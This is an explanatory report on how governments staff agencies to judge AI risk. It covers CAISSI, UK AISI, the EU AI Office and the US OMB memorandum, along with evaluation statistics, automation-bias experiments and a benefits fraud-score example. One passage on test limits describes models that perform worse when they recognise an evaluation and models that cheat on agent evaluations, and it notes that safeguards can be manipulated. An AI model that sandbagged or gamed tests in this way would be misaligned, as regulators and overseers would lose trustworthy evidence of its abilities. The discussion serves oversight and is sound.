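# Staffing government agencies with people who can judge AI risk and have the authority to act

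## What the officials do and where they work

Governments run artificial intelligence (AI) systems in their own offices, test the models that companies build, and regulate those companies. Each job requires officials who can tell a serious risk from a minor one, and someone with the legal power to act on what those officials find. In the United States in 2026, the expertise and the legal power were in different offices. The Commerce Department unit that tests the most advanced models cannot restrict them. In June the department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, restricted two models made by the company Anthropic, but the bureau is not mainly a testing body. S&P Global (2026) reported that when the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, was asked at a House budget hearing whether it had done its own analysis, he said that assessment happened elsewhere in the department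 and named the testing unit.

The models at issue there were frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that the term describes a moving benchmark. Today's frontier model will therefore soon be an ordinary one. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or the harm of a failure, such as testing, monitoring, review by a person, or limits on who gets access. The civil service is the unelected staff of government, whom agencies hire under general rules and who normally stay on when a new government takes office. Ministers or, in the United States, political appointees such as Kessler rank above them and usually sign the orders.

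### Using, testing and regulating

One official might have to decide whether to approve an AI system that helps process claims for government benefits. She needs to know how often the system errs, which claimants bear the errors, whether a caseworker reviews the result before a refusal goes out, and how a claimant can appeal. Such decisions are now common. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses of AI that 41 US agencies reported for 2025, about five times the number for 2023. At the Social Security Administration, 17 uses, just over half of its total, supported service delivery and benefits processing. Brookings also explains why older ways of checking software work poorly for AI. An administrator can trace the logic step by step when a database query gives an odd result, but when an AI system recommends denying a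 benefit, the reasoning may be hard to explain or even reproduce. The official does have the advantage that her agency is the customer, so it can reject the system or switch it off without holding any power over the company that made it.

Government specialists also test how much AI models would help someone break into computer networks. The cyber team described in NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* measures whether models can find weaknesses in software, write code that exploits them and automate the rest of an attack, using both automated tests and human help. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A model that refuses every request about hacking would score poorly on such a test whatever its underlying ability. By May 2026 the unit had completed more than 40 evaluations,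 some of them on unreleased models. Each evaluation produces a finding, but the testers themselves have no power to make the developer act on it.

A regulator can go further and order a fix. Suppose the European Union's AI Office suspects that a model gives attackers more help than its developer has admitted. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the steps the office can take. It can demand the developer's documentation and, if that is not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access that may extend to source code. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk or, in the extreme case, withdraw the model from the market. Before requiring either, it may open a structured dialogue, and if the developer offers commitments, the European Commission can make them legally binding. These powers took effect on 2 August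 2026. They are backed by fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

One agency can do more than one of these jobs. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) draws a comparison with the American car industry, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. The EU AI Office also has powers both to evaluate and to compel. American AI policy instead splits these jobs between agencies, and splits even the testing. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), issued in June, calls for a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and lets the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency,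 decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department's standards institute, which houses the testing unit, is only consulted on the benchmark's design. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order leaves unclear which organisations should do this sort of technical work, and with what resources.

### The main bodies

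The Commerce Department's AI testing unit began as the US AI Safety Institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By the autumn of 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". CAISSI is a research unit inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, and it works with developers through voluntary agreements. According to ABC News, its budget is $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties that combine evaluation with promotion. CAISSI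 is to test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It grew out of a Frontier AI Taskforce, and the government launched it at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. AISI's *Careers* attributes the launch to the view that responsible action on AI requires technical expertise "in the heart of government". The institute advertises pre-release access to several frontier models, but that access depends on the companies' consent. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports in September that the institute would not get to test new models from those two companies, and added that it was the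 second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one.

The EU AI Office is part of an ordinary department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's 2024 AI Act. These models can do many different tasks, and developers build them into many products. The European Commission's *European AI Office* describes a staff of lawyers, economists, policy specialists and technologists. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, put the staff at 145 in July.

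Most other AI systems in Europe fall to national authorities. According to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), every member state must name at least one notifying authority, which designates the bodies that check high-risk systems before they go on sale, and a market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on the market and can demand documents, evaluate a system and impose fines. States had until 2 August 2025 to do this. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries out of a possible 27, and a year after the deadline Denmark had still not named its supervisor, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). A note by the law firm CMS, *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, reports that all the states complied and notified some 2,000 authorities between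 them. The Danish case contradicts the claim that all the states complied. CMS also expects the final list to include insurance regulators, electoral bodies and courts, so the total is a poor guide to how many offices employ anyone able to examine an AI system.

Each US federal agency has a Chief AI Officer, who is responsible for the AI that the agency buys, builds and runs, and for the related safeguards. These officers do not supervise AI developers. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI soon after taking office, but the new administration's budget office kept the post, according to Brookings.

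### The argument for expert officials with authority

The case for staffing these bodies with people who both understand AI risk and can act on it rests on six premises:

1. Safeguards need case-by-case judgement, because the same measure can be excessive for one system and too weak for another.
2. That judgement takes technical knowledge of AI and knowledge of policy and law.
3. Knowledge changes outcomes only when someone joins it to authority.
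4. Ordinary government hiring supplies too few people who have it.
5. Experts outside government can help but cannot fully replace them.
6. Officials must be free to give answers that their superiors, or the companies, do not want to hear.

People who work on AI policy dispute every one of these.

Washington's case-by-case judgement of AI companies drew criticism from several sides. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described a White House that opposed AI regulation in principle but shaped the industry by intervening with single companies, with no clear rules and much uncertainty as a result. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that private letters to individual firms were replacing transparent rules that apply equally to all. When a Republican raised a similar challenge, Kessler answered that more regulation does not amount to more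 national security. Anthropic took a middle position, accepting in a statement quoted in AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Most of this criticism is aimed at secret and unbounded discretion. It does not settle the harder question of whether a fixed rule could separate dangerous models from harmless ones as frontier models advance, though a published rule would at least restrain officials as well as firms.

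Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, thought a lack of experts in government explained much of what went wrong in June. He told Politico, in remarks that PYMNTS reprinted, that the Trump administration had dismissed the risks and had not hired the specialists, which left an "almost vibes-based system" for deciding which models to approve. Khan served the other party, and Kessler maintained that the government makes its own independent assessments, so Khan's claim needs better evidence than one quotation. *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy*, from the free-market think tank AEI, raises the deeper objection that good standards emerge slowly from practitioners and experience, and that a licensing regime would protect incumbents. If that is right, a regulator needs less expertise because it should decide less. The objection has little force for the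 benefits official, though, because someone at her agency has to decide whether to use the system.

Testers who cannot order changes may still affect what reaches the public. NIST says that its agreements with developers lead to voluntary product improvements, and a company that learns of a dangerous flaw before release has its own reasons to fix it. This arrangement is weakest when the testers and the company disagree about how serious a flaw is, or when the company stops sharing its models, as the reports about UK AISI suggest can happen. An office with authority but no technical knowledge is also weak, because whoever signs the order must take the technical case on trust.

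Brookings lists hiring barriers that American officials have complained of for years: salaries well below the private sector's, few prospects of promotion, and slow recruitment, particularly for jobs that need a security clearance. These obstacles are real, but they may not always be what limits staffing. NIST's careers page for CAISSI, as updated on 30 September 2026, describes six teams and marks each as not hiring. Since the unit has no vacancies, the application process doesn't explain its size. The likelier cause seems to be its budget, or the priorities of the people who set it.

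Some critics would prefer outside assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the June order lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the threshold for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors. These centres already have secure premises and technical staff, and they do not depend on AI developers for money because their contracts restrict other work. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, however, and their officials would have to understand an assessor's report well enough to know when to doubt it. The proposal therefore supports checking the government's experts more than it supports replacing them.

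The most current dispute is over independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in the November report that ABC News carried, that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees might soften or suppress findings out of deference to the industry. The same report said that CAISSI, which has no permanent director, had stopped publishing its research. That is too sweeping, since NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a CAISSI draft about evaluation methods. But guidance on how to test differs from published results on a named company's model, and Congress had begun to ask in August about the missing reports on particular systems. Others welcomed the White House arrangement, expecting that closeness to the president would bring the unit more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument for combining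 testers' knowledge with authority contains a tension, because the surest way to do it is to place testers near the people who hold authority, who also have the most reason to want a particular answer.

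## What an official must know to judge AI risk

People arguing over who should be first to see CAISSI's findings assume that the recipient can tell what a finding is worth. That takes competence to judge AI risk, which is the ability to use evidence about an AI system to estimate how likely the system is to cause a particular harm, how bad the harm would be, and how well the evidence supports each estimate.

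General AI literacy falls well short of what an official needs to judge AI risk. A literate official knows roughly what AI systems do and where they tend to fail. She suspects that a benefits system makes mistakes, but she may not know how to find out how many. Skill in using AI tools is also different from the ability to judge their risks. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the Central Bank of Ireland on how generative AI affects performance in complex knowledge work. Someone who does well in such a trial works better with the tool, but might still be unable to say whether it is safe to give to the public.

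Skill in building AI systems is closer to what an official needs, since engineers know how training and setup change what a model can do. But an engineer may not know which step of making a biological weapon is the hard one, or when a claimant has a right to appeal. Assessing risk also requires looking for the conditions under which a system fails, while engineers spend most of their effort getting it to work.

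### The parts of competence

Much of the work is reading evaluations, and sometimes designing them. A reader has to find out which tasks the testers set, how many attempts the model had, what tools it could use and what counted as success. According to NIST, CAISI's Applied Systems team checks tests for construct, predictive and statistical validity. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure, predictive validity if its scores predict what happens outside the test, and statistical validity if the data are strong enough to support the conclusion. A model could score highly on a multiple-choice virology exam and still be of little use in a laboratory, in which case the exam is a poor measure of biological danger however many questions it contains.

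It takes a biologist to judge whether that example is realistic, which is why the definition should include knowledge of the harm. A cybersecurity specialist knows how much work it takes to get from finding a software flaw to writing code that exploits it. A benefits agency needs someone who knows benefits law. A 2 percent error rate might be tolerable if the system only decides the order in which caseworkers open files, but if it stops payments, the same rate could put the agency in breach of its legal duties.

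Both kinds of official need statistics, because developers and vendors usually report results as rates from limited samples, and an average can hide a group of claimants for whom the system does much worse. They need law and procedure to know what their office may demand and what record a court or an appeal body will expect. Someone also has to explain the uncertainty to a decision-maker who may read only one page. That explanation has to distinguish "the model cannot do this" from "the model did not do this when we tried", because the two lead to different decisions and the second is usually the accurate one.

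One person can have several of these skills. Many scientists can both design a test and analyse the results, and an experienced benefits lawyer can learn enough statistics to question a vendor's error rates. Two such people might be enough for a narrow system in a single agency. An office that examines frontier models needs a team, because a single model may raise questions about cyberattacks, pathogens and chemistry, and hardly anyone is expert in all three. Explaining uncertainty is harder to divide among colleagues, because whoever briefs the minister has to understand the whole finding, including the parts that others produced.

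### What official texts require

Article 70(3) of the EU's AI Act requires member states to give their national authorities enough permanently available staff (European Commission, *Article 70*, July 2026 version). Their expertise must include an "in-depth understanding" of AI technologies, data and computing, personal data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks, as well as knowledge of the relevant standards and law. The requirement reads most naturally as applying to the staff as a group, so an authority could comply with a lawyer, a security engineer and a data scientist who each know part of the list.

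The list covers law and kinds of harm well, but it omits statistics, evaluation design and how to explain results. It also sets no minimum number of staff and no test of what they know. Its enforcement depends on reporting. Member states must reassess their needs every year and tell the Commission every two years whether their authorities have adequate money and staff. The Commission passes these reports to a board, which may make recommendations. If the EU has some 2,000 market surveillance authorities, as CMS reported, few of them can have deep knowledge of every subject on the list.

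The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's central human resources agency, says its AI strategy includes guidance on skills-based hiring and a competency model for AI roles. A competency model lists the knowledge, skills and behaviours a job demands, and managers can use it to write vacancies and compare applicants. A model for AI roles helps an agency find a machine-learning engineer, but it is less useful for deciding what the engineer's manager and the lawyer who will rely on the engineer's report must know, because neither of them has an AI role.

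CAISSI's careers page describes teams by their tasks. The Chem/Bio and Cyber teams each develop, run and interpret tests for one family of harms. Agent Security examines attacks on AI systems, such as poisoned training data or the hijacking of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Frontier Assessment compares American and foreign models and writes briefings and memos for the rest of government, and Partnerships manages agreements with developers. The staff NIST mentions are engineers, AI researchers, security experts in the cyber and biological fields, and measurement scientists. Of the three descriptions, this one has the most detail on testing and the least on law, which makes sense for a unit with no legal powers. A regulator that copied its staffing would have good evidence but would lack staff who could turn that evidence into an order.

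Failing to define the AI workforce can make staffing harder to plan. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this problem at the Defense Department, which had invested billions of dollars in AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions required AI skills, so it could not assess its current AI workforce or forecast what it would need. The department had drawn up a set of AI work roles, but it had no timetable for the remaining steps, such as entering the roles in its personnel databases and developing a qualification programme, and had made no one responsible for them.

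The department responded in August 2024 with a plan to code the roles by September 2026 and finish the remaining work by March 2027, and said it needed more money. By September 2025 it had sent GAO nothing further, and all three of GAO's recommendations were still open. Part of the problem was that some planning documents used the terms "digital talent" and "innovation workforce", which include AI staff along with many other people. A department that counts staff this way can report a large workforce without knowing whether anyone in it can read an evaluation.

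### Zero successes in 50 attempts

Suppose a developer reports that its model failed all 50 attempts at a dangerous task, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network, and concludes that the model lacks the ability.

Let *p* be the chance that the model succeeds on any one attempt, and assume that the attempts are independent of each other. The chance of 50 failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)^50. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

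(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058, or about 5.8 percent.

A common shortcut, dividing three by the number of attempts, gives 6 percent here. The bound means that if the true rate were higher than 5.8 percent, a test of this size would have less than a one-in-20 chance of showing no successes. It does not mean that the true rate is 5.8 percent, or that there is a 95 percent chance the rate lies below that figure.

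| True success rate per attempt | Chance that 50 attempts show no success | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 10% |
| 1% | 61% | 63% |
| 2% | 36% | 87% |
| 5.8% | 5% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 0.5% | more than 99.9% |

The result is good evidence that the model succeeds less than one time in ten, but weak evidence that it succeeds less than one time in a hundred, because a model with a 1 percent success rate would pass the test more often than not. An attacker who could try such a model a hundred times, and could tell when an attempt had worked, would have a better than even chance of success. To bring the upper bound on the success rate down to 1 percent, the developer would need 299 attempts without a success, and to bring it down to 0.1 percent, 2,995.

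All of this assumes that the attempts are independent. If the developer ran five different tasks ten times each, and the model tends to either succeed every time or fail every time on a given task, the 50 attempts provide little more information than five would. The upper bound on the share of such tasks that the model could do would then be about 45 percent. NIST AI 800-3, which is CAISI guidance on this kind of problem, argues that evaluators should state explicitly which statistical model they use to analyse their results.

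Weak elicitation distorts test results more than a small sample does. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools or extra training. The 5.8 percent applies to the model as the developer set it up that day. A model given a bare prompt and a short time limit may fail a task that it would complete with a debugger and a whole night to work. Refusals also hide ability if the developer left the safeguards on. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at UK AISI, points out in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that people can still manipulate systems with safeguards into behaving outside their intended limits.

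A larger sample does not help if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. A model that performs worse whenever its instructions resemble an evaluation could fail 5,000 times in the laboratory and still succeed in real use, and the formula would give a reassuring upper bound of 0.06 percent on its success rate. Cheating can have the opposite effect and make a model look more capable than it is. NIST notes that CAISI has written about models that cheat on evaluations of AI agents. An official needs to know whether each fault would make the measured success rate too low or too high.

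She would therefore put further questions to the developer:

- How many different tasks did the 50 attempts cover, and who chose them?
- Which version of the model did the testers use, and were its safeguards switched on?
- What tools, time and computing power did it have, and did anyone try to improve its performance with extra training?
- How far did the failed attempts get? A model that completes nine steps out of ten is much closer to success than one that fails at the start. CAISSI's Frontier Assessment team works on measures of such partial progress.
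- Does a person working with the model do better than a person without it? This difference is called uplift, and it can be large even when the model fails on its own. CAISSI's draft on evaluation methods is about measuring it.
- Has anyone outside the development team read the transcripts for signs that the model was responding to the test itself?

Calculating the 5.8 percent takes only a calculator, but to judge the answers to these questions, the official needs people who have run such tests. For the question about partial progress, she also needs someone who knows how real attacks proceed. The acceptable success rate depends on how many people will have access to the model and how bad one success would be, and someone with authority has to set it. The official can tell that person that the model did not succeed in 50 attempts with these tools, that a success rate of up to about one in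 17 would fit that result, and that nobody has yet tested the model with better tools.

### How officials weigh advice from algorithms

Officials also receive advice from AI systems. Human review is one of the most common safeguards on this advice, including under the US rules for high-impact AI, but it works only if the reviewer can tell good advice from bad. Reviewers may rely too much on automated advice (automation bias) or follow it mainly when it fits what they already believe, including stereotypes (selective adherence).

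In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people follow algorithms more readily than human experts, and whether they follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. In the first, 605 people saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were again no more inclined to follow the algorithm, but they followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

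The third experiment is the most relevant, because its 1,345 participants were civil servants. They too showed no automation bias, and this time there was no selective adherence either. The researchers suggest that Dutch officials had become alert to discrimination after a recent scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm. If so, the officials' judgement may worsen as memories of the scandal fade.

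*'Just like I thought'* tested how Dutch police officers responded to recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. Explaining how the system had reached a recommendation made no difference to their trust. Such officers would catch a faulty recommendation when their intuition was sound, but a correct one would do little to change their minds when their intuition was wrong.

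A more recent experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), compared 236 cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had also attended university. Each participant had to decide ten times, within seconds, whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the suggestion was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

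The cadets changed their answers in 6.5 percent of cases and the public in 11.6 percent. (A summary table in the same paper gives higher rates, 14 and 23 percent, with a similar gap.) Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 percent when it was not, and it hardly mattered whether the adviser was a human or a machine. The amount of testing made almost no difference to how often the public switched. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. They think the cadets' training is a likely reason but say they cannot prove it.

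That reason is uncertain, because the two groups differed in other ways. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after three years in which AI tools had spread widely. The cadets were also much better at the task, identifying 77 percent of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, while the public identified 52 percent, which is close to chance. People who are nearly guessing have good reason to take advice, so some of the public's switching may have been sensible. Skill at recognising aircraft could explain much of why the two groups switched at different rates, but it explains less well why only the cadets paid attention to testing.

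Distrusting an automated system can be as harmful as trusting it. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the crew overrode the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. They also report earlier research in which people made more automation bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Reviewers have little reason to check a recommendation closely after seeing a hundred good ones in a row.

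In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. Caseworkers at a benefits agency will therefore overrule an AI system less often if doing so means filling in three more forms. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested different forms of AI advice on 3,793 British and American adults. It found that the advice could reduce familiar errors of judgement, such as spending more on a failing project because of the money already spent, depending on the design of the advice and the type of error.

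These experiments apply fairly directly to the benefits official, whose caseworkers receive algorithmic recommendations about individuals. They apply less well to an official at CAISSI or the EU AI Office, who mostly reads human-written reports about a model, has days or weeks to do so, and may have no correct answer to check hers against. Selective adherence probably transfers best, since it appeared with human advisers as well as algorithms. An official who already thinks fears about AI are exaggerated will find a result of 0 in 50 convincing, while one who thinks the opposite will question whether the testers elicited the model's full abilities.

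### Competent offices

Nobody has measured whether agencies with more competent staff make better decisions about AI risk. The nearest evidence comes from government purchasing. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) covers 122,533 US federal contracts for services and construction works that 96 bureaus in 23 agencies awarded between 2010 and 2015. It measures a bureau's competence by its employees' answers to a question in the yearly federal staff survey: "How would you rate the overall quality of work done by your work unit?"

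Comparing agencies directly is misleading, probably because competent agencies take on harder projects. NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the highest competence scores, yet their contracts ran over time and budget more than those of the Justice Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs, which had the lowest. The researchers therefore looked at what happened after the deaths of relatively young and well-paid managers and other white-collar staff, because such deaths disrupt an office for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of its contracts. On this method, a rise of one standard deviation in competence roughly halved how often a bureau had to renegotiate its contracts, and reduced cost overruns by 29 percent and delays by 23 percent. If every bureau had been as competent as one in the top tenth, the government would have saved about $2.6 billion a year in overruns.

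The estimate assumes that a death affects contracts only by lowering the office's overall competence, but a manager's death could also delay the contracts she was handling. The competence score is also a self-assessment. But the survey covers whole bureaus with hundreds of employees, most of whom do no purchasing, so the answers are unlikely to just reflect how the contracts went.

Decarolis and colleagues looked separately at how cooperation, incentives and skills contributed to an office's competence, and found several signs that cooperation mattered most. This is their most useful result for AI agencies, though it is only suggestive because they could not estimate the three effects cleanly. It fits the nature of the work, since a complex purchase requires technical, legal and commercial knowledge from different people over months or years, much as an AI evaluation requires a biologist,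 a statistician and a lawyer. The researchers conclude that certifying individual purchasing officers may not be enough, and that governments could certify whole offices too. Similarly, an authority could meet Article 70(3) by employing experts with the listed knowledge, but it would get little of the benefit if those experts never spoke to each other.

The size of the effect does not carry over to AI risk, because a purchasing office learns within a year or two whether a project was late and can adjust. An office that judges catastrophic risks may never find out whether a model it passed was dangerous or a model it held back was harmless. More scrutiny also does not make up for a lack of competence. Marginal Revolution's *Oversight of cost overruns does not always help* (2019) quotes an analysis of 262,857 federal projects, based on a rule that officers must actively oversee a contractor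 only when the budget exceeds a set threshold. Oversight increased delays by 6 to 14 percent and raised overruns slightly, and it was most obstructive for contractors with no experience of public projects. An AI regulator whose staff know only how to ask for more documents could have a similar effect on small developers.

### Training generalists

Most civil servants who deal with AI will never be specialists, so governments train them. Wallich told GovInsider that a frontier AI course he developed with a colleague at UK AISI was in high demand and had reached more than 400 civil servants. The British civil service employs around half a million people, and the 400 figure measures only attendance, not whether participants became better at judging evaluations. The West Point results are more encouraging, but cadets spend years at the academy, in a curriculum that includes working with AI, and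 a short course may do much less.

A short course could even do some harm. In the earlier nine-country survey from which the public sample came, Horowitz and Kahn found that over-reliance on AI did not simply fall as people learned more about it. The pattern resembled the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. A day of training could have this effect on officials if it taught them the vocabulary and made them more confident. Exercises would probably help more than lectures. Research that Kahn and colleagues review found that the best remedies for automation bias make people check the output independently, which officials would do if they spent an afternoon finding the faults in a real evaluation report. A government could test such a course cheaply by giving officials a flawed report before and after it and counting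 the faults they find.

Another objection is that generalists with good advisers are enough. Ministers decide on nuclear power and vaccines without being physicists or immunologists. Generalists often know the law and the workings of government better than specialists do, and a specialist may overrate the risks she has spent her career on. The cadets offer some support for this view. They were novices at judging AI systems, but they still gave more weight to an adviser that had been extensively tested, as a sensible generalist would.

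But a generalist can use that signal only if someone reliable provides it. In the 0-in-50 case, she can learn in an hour to ask how many tasks the test covered and what tools the model had, but she cannot tell whether the developer's answer about elicitation describes a serious effort or a token one. The arrangement works if her own specialists can tell and she trusts them. If her only adviser is the developer, she cannot check the claim that matters most. If two advisers disagree, the Dutch police experiment suggests she will believe the one who confirms what she already thought.

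The objection is therefore mostly right about the official who signs the decision, but wrong about her office. She can be a generalist if she understands the limits of a test result well enough to question it and some of her advisers are specialists who do not work for the company. Wallich wants governments to build this capacity faster, and GovInsider warns that officials may otherwise have to justify decisions "you do not fully understand and cannot fully trace". The number of specialists an office needs depends on what it decides. A benefits agency that buys one narrow system might manage with a statistician and a good lawyer, while an office that judges frontier models needs people who could run the tests themselves.

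## Fitting safeguards to the risk inside agencies that use AI

An agency that can spare one statistician and one lawyer for AI has to decide which tools they should spend their time on. The usual guide is proportionality, which means making the burden of a safeguard fit the likelihood and severity of the harm it prevents. That burden includes money, staff hours, and delays for people whom a good tool would have helped.

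Proportionality requires more checks on a tool that could stop someone's income, as well as fewer on low-risk tools. It can sound like leniency, partly because officials tend to invoke it when they want fewer checks. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, told US agencies that safeguards should be "proportionate to the anticipated risk" in a sentence about cutting redundancy and unnecessary burden. Proportionality also rules out most uniform requirements. An outside test for every AI system would be easy to enforce, but far too heavy for a tool that tidies up meeting notes and perhaps too light for one that helps diagnose cancer.

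Cost-benefit analysis is more similar to proportionality, but it adds up everyone's gains and losses, so enough money saved on fraud could outweigh the harm to honest claimants whose payments stop. Under proportionality, the savings do not cancel that harm. A safeguard, such as a second look at each case, is justified if it would prevent enough of the harm to be worth the work.

An agency can get the fit wrong by reviewing harmless tools too heavily or dangerous tools too lightly. OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* argues that heavy review has held back AI in federal recruitment, where filling a job takes 87 days on average. Overly light review is harder to notice, because managers complain about delays straight away, while a dangerous tool that passed a weak review looks like an efficient approval until someone traces a harm back to it. Each error also makes the other more likely,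 because a statistician who spends a week reviewing a meeting-notes tool has less time to review a fraud-detection tool.

### The American procedure

Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and manage. He issued memorandum M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. It was still in force in August 2026, when Kupor (2026) told agencies in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* to follow the memorandum wherever his own advice conflicted with it. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from its minimum safeguards.

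An agency first decides whether a use of AI is high-impact, meaning that its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A use can be high-impact even if a person reviews every output. Vought lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, forecasting crime, screening job applicants and detecting fraud against government services. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, who can reverse the official's decision at any time.

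For each high-impact use, the agency must then follow seven minimum practices:

- Test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects real conditions. An agency without access to the model can query the service and study the outputs, or give the vendor test data to run.
- Write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and an official must sign to accept the risk.
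- Monitor the system for poor performance and unexpected harm.
- Train the people who operate it, on that system in particular.
- Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
- Give people whom a decision harms a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
- Let users and the public submit feedback.

Pilots are exempt from the practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies them, though agencies should still apply the practices where they can. The memorandum sets no maximum number of people or months for a pilot. This could matter a good deal, because Brookings found that nearly 60 percent of the uses with a known status were pilots or had not yet been deployed.

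For anything else, an agency that wants to skip a practice needs a waiver, a recorded decision to exempt a particular use from a required safeguard. Only the Chief AI Officer can grant one, and she cannot delegate the decision. She must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its setting, that following the practice would leave people's safety or rights less protected overall, or that it would be "an unacceptable impediment" to the agency's most important work. She must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, but OMB does not have to approve it. She must also recertify it every year and can revoke it at any time. The agency must publish a summary of its waivers with the reasons for them, or state that it has none.

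Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices for their high-impact uses. An agency must safely discontinue any use that does not comply. It must also stop using a compliant system that performs badly if it cannot reduce the risk.

The current memorandum's grounds for a waiver are worded almost the same as those in the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum, although Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, considers them looser. Other changes she lists look more important. The pilot exemption is new, and agencies no longer have to give the public notice in plain language or let people opt out. Without notice, a claimant may not know that an AI system had any part in her case, which would leave her little reason to use the appeal that the current memorandum provides.

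### Two tools in one benefits agency

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI assistant to draft letters to claimants and a second system to give each claim a fraud score. The agency receives 100,000 claims a year, 1 percent of them fraudulent. The second system flags 90 percent of the fraudulent claims and 5 percent of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
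| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flags are correct, or about 15 percent. The vendor could truthfully advertise the system as 95 percent accurate, because it classifies 94,950 of the 100,000 claims correctly, but a system that never flagged a claim would be 99 percent accurate.

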